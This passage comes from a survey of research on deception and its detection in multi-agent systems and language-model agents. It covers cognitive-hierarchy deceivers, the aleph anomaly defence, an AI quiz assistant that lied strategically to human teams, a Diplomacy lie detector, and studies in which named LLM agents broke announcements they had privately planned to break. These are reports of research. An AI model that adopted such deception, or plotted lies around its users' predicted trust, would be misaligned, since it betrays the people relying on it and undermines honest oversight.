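- An agent at level −1 has no model of its partner and simply reacts to what happened last.
- An agent at level 0 infers what its partner wants from the partner's actions, assuming that the partner is at level −1.
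- An agent at level 1 models a level-0 partner, including what that partner believes about it.
- An agent at level 2 models a level-1 partner, so it can recognise an attempt to mislead a level-0 agent.

A level-0 receiver that uses Bayes' rule does not consider the hypothesis that its partner is trying to influence its beliefs, so it will never conclude that a level-1 partner is manipulating it, however long it watches. Sobel's receiver is better placed because it knows from the start that its adviser may be an enemy.

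If the receiver adds a level of theory of mind, an adviser one level higher can still predict its check. To model every partner that can model it, the receiver would need a model that contained a complete copy of itself, including that model, and so on without end. Extra levels also take a lot of computing and may help little. Aitchison and colleagues stopped at second-order theory of mind in their hidden-role game, citing a finding that deeper levels bring limited benefit.

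Agents can learn this kind of manipulation without designers programming it by hand. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents learning agents that steer a partner's Bayesian beliefs. The reward they train on determines whether they steer those beliefs towards cooperation, concealment or confusion.

### A sender that passes for random

Alon and colleagues' main test is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The players exchange no messages, so any deception must happen through the offers.

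The level-0 receiver considers three possible senders. One makes random offers and ignores the receiver's replies. The other two want to keep as much as they can, and gain only from what they keep above a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5. They start with a low offer, raise it after a refusal and lower it after an acceptance.

The receiver does best to refuse a threshold sender's low offers until the sender will go no higher. Refusing a random sender's offer doesn't affect the next one, so the receiver takes whatever it gets.

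A level-1 sender pretends to be random so that the receiver will accept low offers. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would be very unlikely to make. Suppose it opens with 0.5. A random sender makes each of the 11 offers with probability 1/11. A threshold sender choosing among the same offers with β = 10, which matches the noise level in the simulations, would open with 0.5 about once in 235 games. If the receiver starts with equal probabilities for the three senders, this offer raises the probability that the sender is random from 33% to 91%.

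The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one, so low offers alone aren't evidence against a random sender. They fit a threshold sender better, which gradually reduces the effect of the high opening, but in the simulations a random sender remained the more likely explanation for all 12 rounds. The deceiver with the lower threshold kept about 40% more than the receiver expected, and the one with the higher threshold kept about 70% more.

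Alon and colleagues also count it as deception when a level-0 receiver refuses offers so that a threshold sender will raise them. This stretches the term, because the threshold sender has no model of the receiver and so can't hold false beliefs about it.

### Two tests for an unknown kind of partner

The receiver in this game goes wrong because it considers only how probable each offer is. A random sender is exactly as likely to make twelve offers of 0.1 in a row as to produce any other particular sequence. But random senders seldom produce sequences that are so repetitive or pay so little, and the aleph defence tests for both.

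The *typicality test* compares the pattern of the partner's actions with the patterns that a given type of partner usually produces. If a type acts without regard to the history, the receiver can compare frequencies. The partner passes if, for each action,

|observed frequency − expected frequency| ≤ δ × expected frequency

For example, if a partner should choose an action 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the observed frequency must lie between 60% and 100%. After a single round, the frequency can only be 0% or 100%, so δ has to depend on the length of the record.

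Threshold senders change their offers in response to the receiver's replies, so the ultimatum game needs a different version of the test. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers for each type of sender and compresses each one with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress better than varied ones. The receiver then compresses the real offers and checks whether the result falls between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated results. A sender that keeps offering 0.1 fails because its offers compress too well.

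The *reward test* does the same with the receiver's own earnings. The receiver simulates what it would have earned so far with each type of sender, then checks whether its real total falls between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles. In both percentile tests, a larger parameter makes the test stricter. A value of 0.1 accepts the middle 80% of the simulated results, while 0.3 accepts only the middle 40%.

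If a type fails either test in any round, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out all three types, the receiver concludes that its model doesn't cover this sender and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every further offer, a strategy known in game theory as *grim trigger*.

If the receiver refuses an offer of 0.1, it loses 0.1 and the sender loses 0.9. A receiver that made a new decision each time would accept, and a level-1 sender could predict that. The threat to refuse is credible only because the receiver's program carries it out automatically.

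### What a deceiver has to give up

Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows both tests and their settings. It can still pose as a random sender, but it then has to pay roughly what a random sender would pay. Random offers average 0.5, so a receiver that accepts them all should earn approximately these totals:

| Rounds played | Average total | 10th percentile (ω = 0.1) | 30th percentile (ω = 0.3) |
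|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

A sender that opened with 0.5 and then kept offering 0.1 would have paid 0.7 after three rounds, which is just below even the looser limit. To pass the looser test for the whole game, it would have to pay at least 4.6, or 0.38 a round. The stricter one would require 0.45 a round. This is what would be left for each deceiver, after subtracting its threshold:

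| Average offer | Low-threshold sender's gain per round | High-threshold sender's gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| **0.10** (no tests) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| **0.38** (ω = 0.1) | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| **0.45** (ω = 0.3) | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The receiver doesn't have to keep the tests secret, because a deceiver can pass them only by leaving the receiver about as well off as a random sender would.

With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the simulated deceivers adapted by varying their offers more and paying more, until the receiver's total fell too low and triggered the alarm. The ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. With δ raised to 0.3, the low-threshold sender triggered the alarm after six rounds. Across all settings, the reward test usually detected the deceiver before the typicality test did.

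In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, an earlier version of the work, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) concede that a deeper reasoner can manipulate this defence too, because it can predict exactly when the alarm will go off. In the twelfth round, the threat no longer has any force because there are no later offers to refuse.

### A defence that costs nothing

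In the ultimatum game, the receiver loses reward by carrying out its threat. The researchers also tested the defence in a zero-sum game, where the defensive policy involved no such loss.

The row player chooses top or bottom and the column player chooses left, middle or right. One of two payoff tables applies for all 12 rounds. The row player knows which one it is, the column player doesn't, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. These are the row player's points, which the column player loses:

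| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Game 2, top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game 2, bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A row player without a model of its partner assumes each column is equally likely. In game 1, top earns an average of 2 points and bottom 0.67, so the row player mostly plays top. In game 2, it mostly plays bottom. A level-0 column player can therefore tell which game it is in and choose the column that loses it no points.

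A level-1 row player takes advantage of this by opening with bottom in game 1. The column player infers that this is game 2 and chooses left, which would lose it nothing in game 2 but loses it 4 points in game 1. The difference between the players' rewards averaged 7 points.

A level-2 column player recognises the bluff and chooses right, so the deceiver, a level-1 row player, loses 2 points whenever it plays bottom. The deceiver cannot model a partner that recognises its bluff, so it treats the unexpected choices as noise and is the player that needs protection in this match.

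With the aleph defence, the row player detects from the column player's choices that it has met an unknown kind of partner. It can't use the reward test because the payoffs are hidden. It then switches to *minimax*, choosing the row whose worst outcome is least bad. In game 1 this is top, where the worst outcome is 0 instead of −2. The column player's best reply is middle, and both get nothing. An honest row player happens to make the same choice, so the defence leads the row player to drop its failed bluff and play honestly.

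### False alarms

To find out how strict the tests should be, Alon and colleagues combined five values of δ with five values of ω. They ran each combination 50 times, according to their text, though the caption to the results gives 20. The receiver's average earnings per round in the ultimatum game were:

| Sender | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly random** | 0.5 | About 0.4 with loose settings, less with strict ones |
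| **Low-threshold deceiver** | 0.1 | More than 0.1 with most settings, 0.2 with the best |
| **High-threshold deceiver** | 0.1 | Less than 0.1 unless δ and ω are both 0.1 |

The high-threshold deceiver also earned much less, so the defence worked as a deterrent. But the receiver was usually worse off than if it had let the deceiver exploit it.

The receiver raised the most false alarms against random senders. It wrongly broke off the game with nearly half of them even when both parameters were set to 0.1, and with almost all of them under strict settings.

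The design of the tests makes this likely. With ω = 0.1, a random sender has a 20% chance of falling outside the accepted range each round, and the receiver tests every round and gives no second chances. If the rounds were independent, 93% of random senders would fail at least once in 12 rounds. The real figure is lower because each total includes the previous one, but the typicality test adds further chances to fail. These percentiles limit the risk of a false alarm only for a single round, unlike the sequential test described earlier, which limits it over the whole game.

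About half of the failures in the reward test would occur because the receiver had earned too much. Alon and colleagues point out that a receiver could ignore those failures, but they caution that a partner may be generous only until it is ready to exploit the receiver, like the witch who feeds Hansel and Gretel.

No combination worked best against every sender. At best, the defence raised the receiver's score by 0.1 a round against a low-threshold deceiver and lowered it by about 0.1 with a random sender. Even if a single setting achieved both figures, the receiver would gain overall only if it met more low-threshold deceivers than random senders. This comparison ignores any deceivers that the threat deters, but it shows why a receiver with mostly honest partners should hesitate to use the defence in this form.

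The researchers suggest two less drastic responses that might help: replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence and, if the players can communicate, giving a warning first. Neither would help against a partner that imitates a familiar type perfectly, because the tests can't detect it. A partner that behaves very erratically is also hard to judge, because almost any sequence of actions could come from it.

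A mistake in the receiver's own model can also trigger the tests. The simulated receivers knew exactly which simple senders might exist and how noisily those senders chose. A receiver whose model of honest partners was slightly wrong would find many of them atypical. It might also meet a partner simpler than its model assumes. For instance, a level-2 receiver expects a level-1 partner and could raise the alarm over one that doesn't model the receiver at all.

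### Reading too much into a partner's actions

A receiver that reasons more deeply needs the aleph defence less, but it can also raise false alarms. Suppose you wave to a friend in the street, who doesn't wave back. The simplest explanation is that the friend didn't see you. Deeper reasoning might lead you to suppose that the friend saw you and chose to ignore you, or even followed you there to upset you by ignoring you.

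*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain *over-mentalising*, which means attributing more complex intentions to someone than they have. The paper simulates it in the same ultimatum game. A level-2 receiver can see through a level-1 sender that pretends to be random. But the deceiver's opening works because a random sender might have made it, so the receiver may also suspect a sender that really is random.

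Suppose that a deceiver opens with 0.5 in 60% of games, while a random sender does so in 9%. A receiver that initially thought the two equally likely would be 87% sure that it faced a deceiver after seeing that opening, and would start refusing offers to put pressure on the sender. If the sender were actually random, it wouldn't respond to the pressure, and the receiver would lose the money it refused. In the simulations, overly cautious agents did lose rewards by treating sincere partners as tricksters.

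Suspicion can also make honest signals useless. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates buyers whose choices give a seller clues about what they want. Buyers with theory of mind learned to hide their preferences, for example by showing interest in the item they liked less. Suspicious sellers learned to reinterpret the buyers' choices or disregard them. A seller that disregards every choice can't be misled by false clues, but it also learns nothing from honest buyers. The result resembles babbling in cheap-talk theory, except that here it comes from learning.

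The simulations suggest two ways an agent can become too suspicious. It can model its partners as more cunning than they are, or it can combine a shallow model with tests that are too strict, and treat partners as hostile without imagining any plot. Alon and colleagues propose both as possible mechanisms of paranoia in people. Their evidence comes from simulated agents, so it shows that the mechanisms could work this way, but it doesn't show that they do in patients.

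Ideally, a receiver would match its depth of reasoning to the partner. Alon describes this as an open problem in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* and asks, among other questions, what makes an agent change its depth. An agent may over-mentalise because it has mistaken a cooperative task for a competitive one.

### Limits of theory-of-mind defences

A receiver that uses theory of mind to detect deception needs a good model of its partner, and the receiver is easier to fool if the partner has a good model of the receiver. In 2023, Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi examined the limits of such defences in multi-agent systems. According to Alon and colleagues' summary of the results, deceivers do well when they can exploit static play, learning biases and irrationality.

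In static play, the receiver keeps to a fixed policy, so a deceiver can work out which actions will pass the check. It could do this with the value-gap test if it knew the receiver's value function and threshold. A deceiver can also predict a learning bias, such as forgetting old evidence quickly. Irrationality makes it easier to pass off deception as a mistake.

Alon and colleagues also argue that the earlier work is limited because it assumes the receiver can use its theory of mind to tell deceptive intentions from honest ones, at least up to a point. The receiver can't do this against a deceiver that reasons more deeply than it does. The aleph defence drops this assumption, but the receiver then learns only that something is wrong, not what the deceiver wants or which of its statements are still reliable.

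In the doctoral dissertation *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Piazza (2026) argues that the field still lacks a comprehensive framework for analysing deceptive agents, and sets out to build one for both learning and rule-based systems. Piazza also distinguishes manipulation for an agent's own benefit from deceptive behaviour that emerges because agents have misaligned objectives or don't know enough about their situation. A defence that threatens the deceiver's gains should deter the first kind, but it has less effect on an agent that misleads others because it lacks information.

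### An adversarial teammate in a quiz

All the receivers so far were simulated. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an adviser that predicted real people's trust. Teams of three university students and an AI assistant played 25 rounds of trivia. In each round, the students chose a difficulty level and answered the question individually. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided points among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, so it did best by knowing whom to trust. After each round, everyone learned the correct answer.

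In the first ten rounds, the assistant answered honestly and was right 75% of the time. In the other 15, it tried to lower the team's score. The students didn't know it might do this.

The assistant had the correct answer, each student's answer in the current round, and a record of who had been right in earlier rounds. From this, it predicted how the students would divide their points, and then decided whether to lie. With 12 of the teams, it predicted trust from a count of each player's right and wrong answers, much like Jøsang and Ismail's beta system. With the other 13, it used a small neural network trained on data from human players, which predicted the division of points more accurately.

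Both kinds of attack went along with lower scores than the teams' first ten rounds would have predicted:

| Comparison | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|
| **Neural network against no attack** | Less than 1% |
| **Counting model against no attack** | 12% |
| **Neural network against counting model** | Less than 5% |

Only the neural network's attack had a statistically significant effect. This suggests that an adviser does more damage when it can predict trust more accurately. However, the two attackers also differed in how far ahead they planned and in exactly what they tried to maximise, so better predictions may not explain the whole difference in damage.

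The students did become suspicious and gave fewer and fewer points to the assistant's answers, most clearly when it used the neural network. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came too late to prevent significant harm. The teams also didn't learn to give more points to their best player or fewer to their worst. The researchers suggest that the students may have been slow to judge one another, or too similar in ability to tell apart. They also note that the assistant tended to side with the best player when that player was wrong, which may have damaged the player's standing.

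It was reasonable for the students to trust the assistant at first. In the researchers' breakdown by difficulty, which covers 150 of the 250 opening rounds, the students' average accuracy works out to about 42%, far below the assistant's 75%. A receiver using the beta average would have rated the assistant at 0.71 after ten rounds at 75% accuracy, and still at 0.50 if it then gave five wrong answers in a row. The students relied on the assistant more on hard questions, where they were least able to notice a lie.

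The study didn't include an assistant that became unreliable without planning its mistakes. Such an assistant would have lowered the scores too, so the results don't show how much of the damage came from predicting the students' trust. The before-and-after comparison could also reflect changes unrelated to the attack, such as fatigue, although the mix of easy and hard questions stayed about the same.

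Musaffar and colleagues then gave the recorded games to four language models. In each round, a model saw who had been right so far, what everyone had answered and what the students had said in their discussion. It didn't see the question, which it might have been able to answer from memory. The researchers warned the model that one or more players might be giving wrong answers on purpose, and it divided 100 points among the four players.

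Despite the warning, all four models scored significantly lower in the rounds with attacks. Over the whole game, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the students, and GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini did slightly worse. The scores of the two models that reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, dropped the most. The researchers suggest that an early error may grow as the reasoning continues, but they also note that these models' scores had more room to fall because they were the highest in the honest rounds. All four models are much older than current ones.

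In tests, GPT-4o mini scored clearly higher when it saw the students' discussion, but seeing the full history of right and wrong answers helped hardly more than seeing the last three rounds. The discussion may have shown how sure the students were of their answers, which the history of right and wrong answers leaves out.

Each language model only divided the points in games that people had already played, so these were not really teams of language models. The assistant had planned its lies around how people allocate trust, but the lies still misled the models. An attacker that had studied the models themselves might have done more damage.

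The quiz also gave everyone the correct answer after each round. Musaffar and colleagues think people might do worse without such quick feedback, because they would take longer to notice the lies. But the attacker's predictions also depend on knowing who has been right, so late or disputed answers give both the team and the attacker less to learn from.

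## Checking promises made in ordinary language

In the disclosed prisoner's dilemma, players announce "cooperate" or "defect", so a receiver can compare the announcement with the move directly. People and language models write sentences instead, so a receiver first has to work out what the sender promised, to whom and on what condition.

The conditions attached to a promise are easy to miss. In the board game Diplomacy, one player wrote to another, "I can move on Picardy, but only if you move on Belgium." If the other player stays out of Belgium, the sender can leave Picardy alone without breaking a promise. Suppose a partner makes 20 offers like this. The receiver does its part 12 times, and the partner keeps its word in 11 of those cases. Neither acts in the other eight. A receiver that ignores the conditions counts 11 kept promises out of 20, which gives a beta average of 0.55. Counting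 only the 12 promises whose conditions were met gives 0.86.

Diplomacy players talk privately in pairs, so a player can promise the same army to two allies without either seeing the contradiction.

Even the promised action can be unclear. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, had language models play a prisoner's dilemma in which Option A meant defecting and Option B cooperating. One Claude agent wrote, "Let's both cooperate with OptionA going forward", and then both players defected. A receiver that looked for the word "cooperate" would record a broken promise, while one that looked for the named option would record a kept one. The agent may have been deceptive or mixed up the options. It is safer to record the named action and use the payoffs to work out whether it is cooperative.

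### Offers that are too good to be true

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a lie detector for Diplomacy. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and a player wins by capturing 18 of the 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously. By the time a player can compare an ally's orders with the ally's promise, it is too late to react, so the detector has to judge the message beforehand:

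1. A parser translates the message into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation for who does what to whom. This gives a proposal with two parts: the orders the sender wants from the receiver, and the orders the sender promises to give.
2. The detector estimates what each player would gain or lose under different combinations of orders. It uses the value function of CICERO, an agent that plays Diplomacy at a human level.
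3. It calculates three differences, called Bait, Switch and Edge.
4. A small neural network combines these values with a numerical summary of the wording and classifies the message as a lie or the truth.

The three differences are:

| | Calculation |
|---|---|
| **Bait** | The receiver's reward from following the proposal, minus its reward from its own plan, if the sender keeps the promise |
| **Switch** | The reward of a receiver who follows the proposal if the sender keeps the promise, minus its reward if the sender breaks it |
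| **Edge** | The reward of a sender who breaks the promise if the receiver follows the proposal, minus the sender's reward if the receiver doesn't |

For example, suppose that if the sender keeps its promise, the receiver expects 8 points from following the proposal and 5 from sticking to its own plan. The Bait is then 3, so the offer is attractive. If the sender betrays the receiver, following the proposal would earn the receiver only 1 point, so the Switch is 7 and the offer is risky to accept. The betrayal would earn the sender 9 points with the receiver's help and 6 without it, so the Edge is 3 and the offer is useful to a liar.

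In Farrell and Rabin's terms, a promise with a positive Edge is not self-signalling, because even a sender who plans to break it wants the receiver to believe it. A promise is self-committing if it is worth keeping once the receiver believes it. None of the three values measures this, but the same value function could estimate it.

### What the detector caught and missed

The main data came from twelve games that Denis Peskov and colleagues collected, in which players marked their own lies. Of 17,289 messages, 842 (4.9%) contained a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted these lies by keyword and found that only 286 were about moves. They tested the detector on 1,000 messages, of which 80 were lies.

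*Precision* is the share of flagged messages that really are lies, and *recall* is the share of lies that the detector flags.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model judging each message** | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| **Language model comparing proposed with predicted orders** | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| **Earlier neural network (Peskov and colleagues)** | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| **New detector** | 95.0% | 23.8% |
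| **New detector with hand-corrected proposals** | 96.0% | 30.0% |

The new detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. With so few flags, its true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%. The one false alarm was a message from the player controlling Germany, who could have gained by betraying Russia but kept the promise.

A message that the detector doesn't flag is only slightly less likely than average to be a lie. Of the 980 unflagged messages, 61 (6.2%) were lies, compared with 8% of all messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted to maximise recall so that players would stop and question suspicious offers, but their detector flags few messages, and most of those it flags are lies.

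The detector missed 61 lies, and 41 of them contained no proposal to extract because they were about something other than a move, such as friendship or an excuse. It caught 19 of the 39 lies that did contain a proposal, and five more when the researchers corrected its extracted proposals by hand. Better parsing would therefore help, but not with the roughly half of all lies that contain no proposal.

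The five extra catches also suggest that the three values help, but it isn't clear how much because the researchers don't report a version that uses only the wording.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 judged each message. It flagged 45.5% of all messages, and flagging the same number at random would have given a precision of 8%. This is little evidence about larger or newer models. Still, models also had trouble judging honesty from conversation in other early experiments. Curvo (2025), in *The Traitors*, ran a hidden-role game with ten GPT-4o agents, three of them secretly traitors. Only 10% of the loyal agents' votes went to a traitor, whereas random voting in the first round would have achieved 37.5%. Curvo suggests that models may learn to deceive faster than they learn to detect deception. But all ten agents ran on the same model, so the traitors may have survived because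 the others were poor detectors.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also applied their detector to a collection of 40,000 Diplomacy games. It flagged 1.4% of the sampled messages, and reviewers judged 72.7% of those flags correct. The reviewers compared the promised orders with the final ones, so they would have counted a sincere change of mind as a lie. In the smaller data set, by contrast, the players had marked what they considered lies.

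### Recording the plan as well as the promise

An experimenter can separate a planned lie from a change of mind by asking for the plan before the announcement. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agents Lie* with groups of five language-model agents. In each of ten rounds, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action in public and chose its real action after seeing all the announcements. Afterwards, the agents learned what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness.

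There were six games:

- In the *diner's dilemma*, five diners split the bill equally. Each is better off ordering the expensive dish, but all five do better if everyone orders the cheap one.
- In the *bar game*, going out is fun only if fewer than half of the agents go.
- In the *fishing game*, the lake collapses if the agents catch too much in total.
- In the *volunteer's dilemma*, one agent has to volunteer or everyone suffers.
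- In the *public goods game*, agents contribute to a pot that grows and is then shared equally.
- In *weakest link*, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort, and effort is costly.

The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaks that the agent had already written into its private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
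|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's dilemma** | 97% (over 99%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (over 99%) |
| **Bar game** | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| **Fishing** | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| **Public goods** | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| **Weakest link** | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

In the three conditions where agents broke almost every announcement, they had planned more than 90% of the breaks. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, GPT-5.2 agents seldom planned to break their word but often did so after hearing the others. An agent that has offered to volunteer may reasonably withdraw when it hears three more offers, though the group suffers if everyone reasons that way.

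The written plans are self-reports and may not reflect how the models reached their decisions. The instructions may also have encouraged planned deception, because they told agents to maximise their own outcome, asked them separately what they would do and what they would say, and reminded them of the plan before the final choice.

Some broken announcements hurt no one. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and each earned 2.00 points a round. Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and each earned 2.99. Their honesty rate was under 2%, yet their cooperation rate was close to 100%. Schillo's tree has no branch for such an agent, because it rests on the assumption that anyone who intends to cooperate will say so. In the games with numbers, any difference between the announced number and the actual one counted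 as a break, so an agent that announced a catch of three fish and took only two also broke its announcement.

When the statement is about a fact, the experimenter needs to know what the speaker knew. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) checks this in customer-service agents. Each agent first answers a neutral question about whether a customer is entitled to something, such as a refund. The test counts a later false denial as a lie only if the agent answered this question correctly. The 112 cases include 48 in which refusing the customer is right, so an agent can't pass by always agreeing. A receiver can rarely use this test on an adviser, because an adviser with something to gain may already be lying when it answers the first question.

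### Why a record may not transfer

The models' honesty varied so much between games that a record from one game could be misleading in another. Llama kept 90% of its announcements in the fishing game, which would give it a beta average of 0.89 after 100 rounds, but it kept only 1.4% in the bar game. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in weakest link and 38% in the volunteer's dilemma.

Honesty also changed during a game. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 became less honest in the volunteer's dilemma, breaking 10% of its announcements in the first round and more than 30% from the fourth round on.

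A further difficulty is that agents may disagree about what an announcement means. Shi and colleagues also mixed the models. These are the average payoffs per round when one Llama agent played the diner's dilemma with four agents of another model:

| Other four agents | Llama announces | Llama's payoff | Others' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | First | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| **GPT-5.2** | Last | 0.23 | 2.68 |
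| **Claude** | First | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| **Claude** | Last | −0.10 | 2.67 |

According to Shi and colleagues, Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as non-binding. When the others announced that they would order the cheap dish, Llama ordered it too, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama did even worse when it spoke last, because it relied on the extra information this gave it.

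This explains the results for a lone Llama agent, but not all the other results. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 points a round *more*. Llama also clearly didn't act as if its own announcements were binding, since it broke almost all of them when it played with copies of itself.

Mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 agents sometimes stopped deceiving one another. At first they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Shi and colleagues report that by the fourth round the agents admitted they would order the expensive dish, and their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. Their payoffs stayed at 2.00, so the trust scores reflected honesty rather than willingness to cooperate. The deception can't have stopped in every arrangement, because with a single Claude agent announcing first, deception rates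 over the ten rounds averaged 44% for Claude and 66% for GPT-5.2.

A receiver could keep a separate record for each kind of task, much as Ghasemi and Crowley's receiver keeps a separate trust score for each situation. But each record would be shorter, and the receiver would have to rely on a cautious guess in the first rounds of a new task. The partners could also agree in advance on what an announcement commits them to. Shi and colleagues suggest testing explicit instructions of this kind.

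### Predicting people from what they say

Some systems use language models to predict whether a person will keep a promise. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 1,260 recorded rounds of a game similar to the prisoner's dilemma. Forty-two people had each played six rounds with each of five chatbots with different personalities, and could talk with the chatbot before each decision. Eight open-weight language models then predicted each person's choice.

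Nearly all stated decisions (96%) were promises to cooperate, and people broke 27.6% of those promises. The record of earlier decisions separated cooperation from defection fairly well (AUC 0.80). The conversation alone gave an AUC of 0.70, and the two combined gave 0.79. Adding the conversation to the record therefore brought no measurable improvement here, although conversation had helped GPT-4o mini in the quiz with an adversarial teammate.

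A large shift does not show up in the averages. The following figures cover the 646 rounds in which people said what they would do. "The record" means both players' earlier decisions in the same game.

| | Record only | Record and this round's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **All rounds with a stated decision** | 73% correct | 74% correct |
| **Rounds in which people kept their word** | 76% correct | 95% correct |
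| **Rounds in which people broke their word** | 65% correct | 17% correct |

When given the conversation, the models mostly predicted that people would do what they said. People kept their word in 470 of the 646 rounds, so always predicting this would have been right 73% of the time. The models did hardly better than that, and they missed the broken promises, which a receiver most needs to predict.

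The models did worst when a person announced a choice they had not made before in that game. On average, the models put the chance that the person would follow through at 13% from the record alone and at 69% after reading the conversation. People followed through in 40% of these rounds, so the announcements were informative, but the models gave them too much weight.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the models a list that matched each earlier statement with what the person had done next. The average prediction fell from 69% to 40%, the same as the observed rate. The close match is partly luck, because it rests on only 53 rounds, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. But the list also improved predictions about people who had already broken their word. The models had predicted that these people would cooperate 60% of the time. The list reduced this to 40%, while showing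 the models the earlier conversations reduced it only to 49%. These people actually cooperated 29% of the time. A receiver that uses a language model should therefore match promises with actions itself and give the model the pairs, instead of expecting the model to find them in a transcript.

The partner mattered here as well. People kept their word 82% of the time with the agreeable chatbot and 68% of the time with the extraverted one. The models predicted almost the same cooperation rate with both chatbots (64.5% and 63.1%), but people actually cooperated in 70.6% and 54.5% of rounds. The chatbots differed in both how they played and how they talked, so the experiment can't show which of the two affected people's honesty.

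The predictors were medium-sized models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the stakes were low. Stronger models may weigh promises better.

### Apologies and what follows them

A partner that breaks a promise may apologise, and the receiver must then decide whether to trust it again. Ufeoshi and colleagues gave pairs of language-model agents the result of an imaginary earlier round. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had written and then chose its next move. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model.

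How well an apology predicted cooperation depended on the model. After defecting against a partner that cooperated, Claude Opus 4.8 was more likely to cooperate if it had apologised (73% of cases) than if it had not (41%). In the same situation, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated after at least 96% of their apologies, but they apologised almost every time, so there were too few cases without an apology to compare. After both agents had defected, Mistral Large 3 was less likely to cooperate if it had apologised (49%) than if it had not (94%).

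Mistral also apologised when it was the victim. In the version without further history, agents that had cooperated with a defector apologised in all 30 trials, and every trial then ended with both agents defecting.

In a second experiment, agents could add compensation by taking over some of the other agent's penalty points. Sobel's model and the theory of costly signals would lead a receiver to take such an apology more seriously. These are the results after an agent had defected against a cooperating partner:

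| Model | Apologies with compensation | Compensating agent then cooperated | Both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 14 of 30 | 36% | 21% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

When Claude apologised without paying, both agents cooperated in 56% of trials, so payment was associated with less cooperation. But the agents chose whether to pay, and the groups are small. Paying was also a weak sacrifice, because the points came from an imaginary round and the experiment ended after the next move.

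The last two columns measure different things. Mistral cooperated in 60% of the trials in which it had paid, but its partner almost never cooperated. A receiver that counted only mutual cooperation would blame the apologising agent for its partner's defection. To judge whether an apology was honest, the receiver should look at what the apologising agent did next.

### Rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice

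A receiver that has learned to distrust promises can become too distrustful. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured both too much trust and too much distrust in a simplified simulation of New York City, where 150 language-model agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 others tried to talk them into routes past advertising billboards. The travellers couldn't tell which group another agent belonged to, and they could also get honest directions from one another. The researchers repeatedly retrained both groups on examples of good and bad behaviour.

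*Resistance* is the share of persuaders' billboard suggestions that travellers did not follow in their next move. *Over-refusal* is the share of fellow travellers' helpful suggestions that travellers did not follow.

| | Rejected bad advice | Rejected good advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before retraining** | 93.5% | 88.2% | 5.2 points |
| **Eighth version** | 93.9% | 83.1% | 10.8 points |
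| **A traveller who ignores all advice** | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

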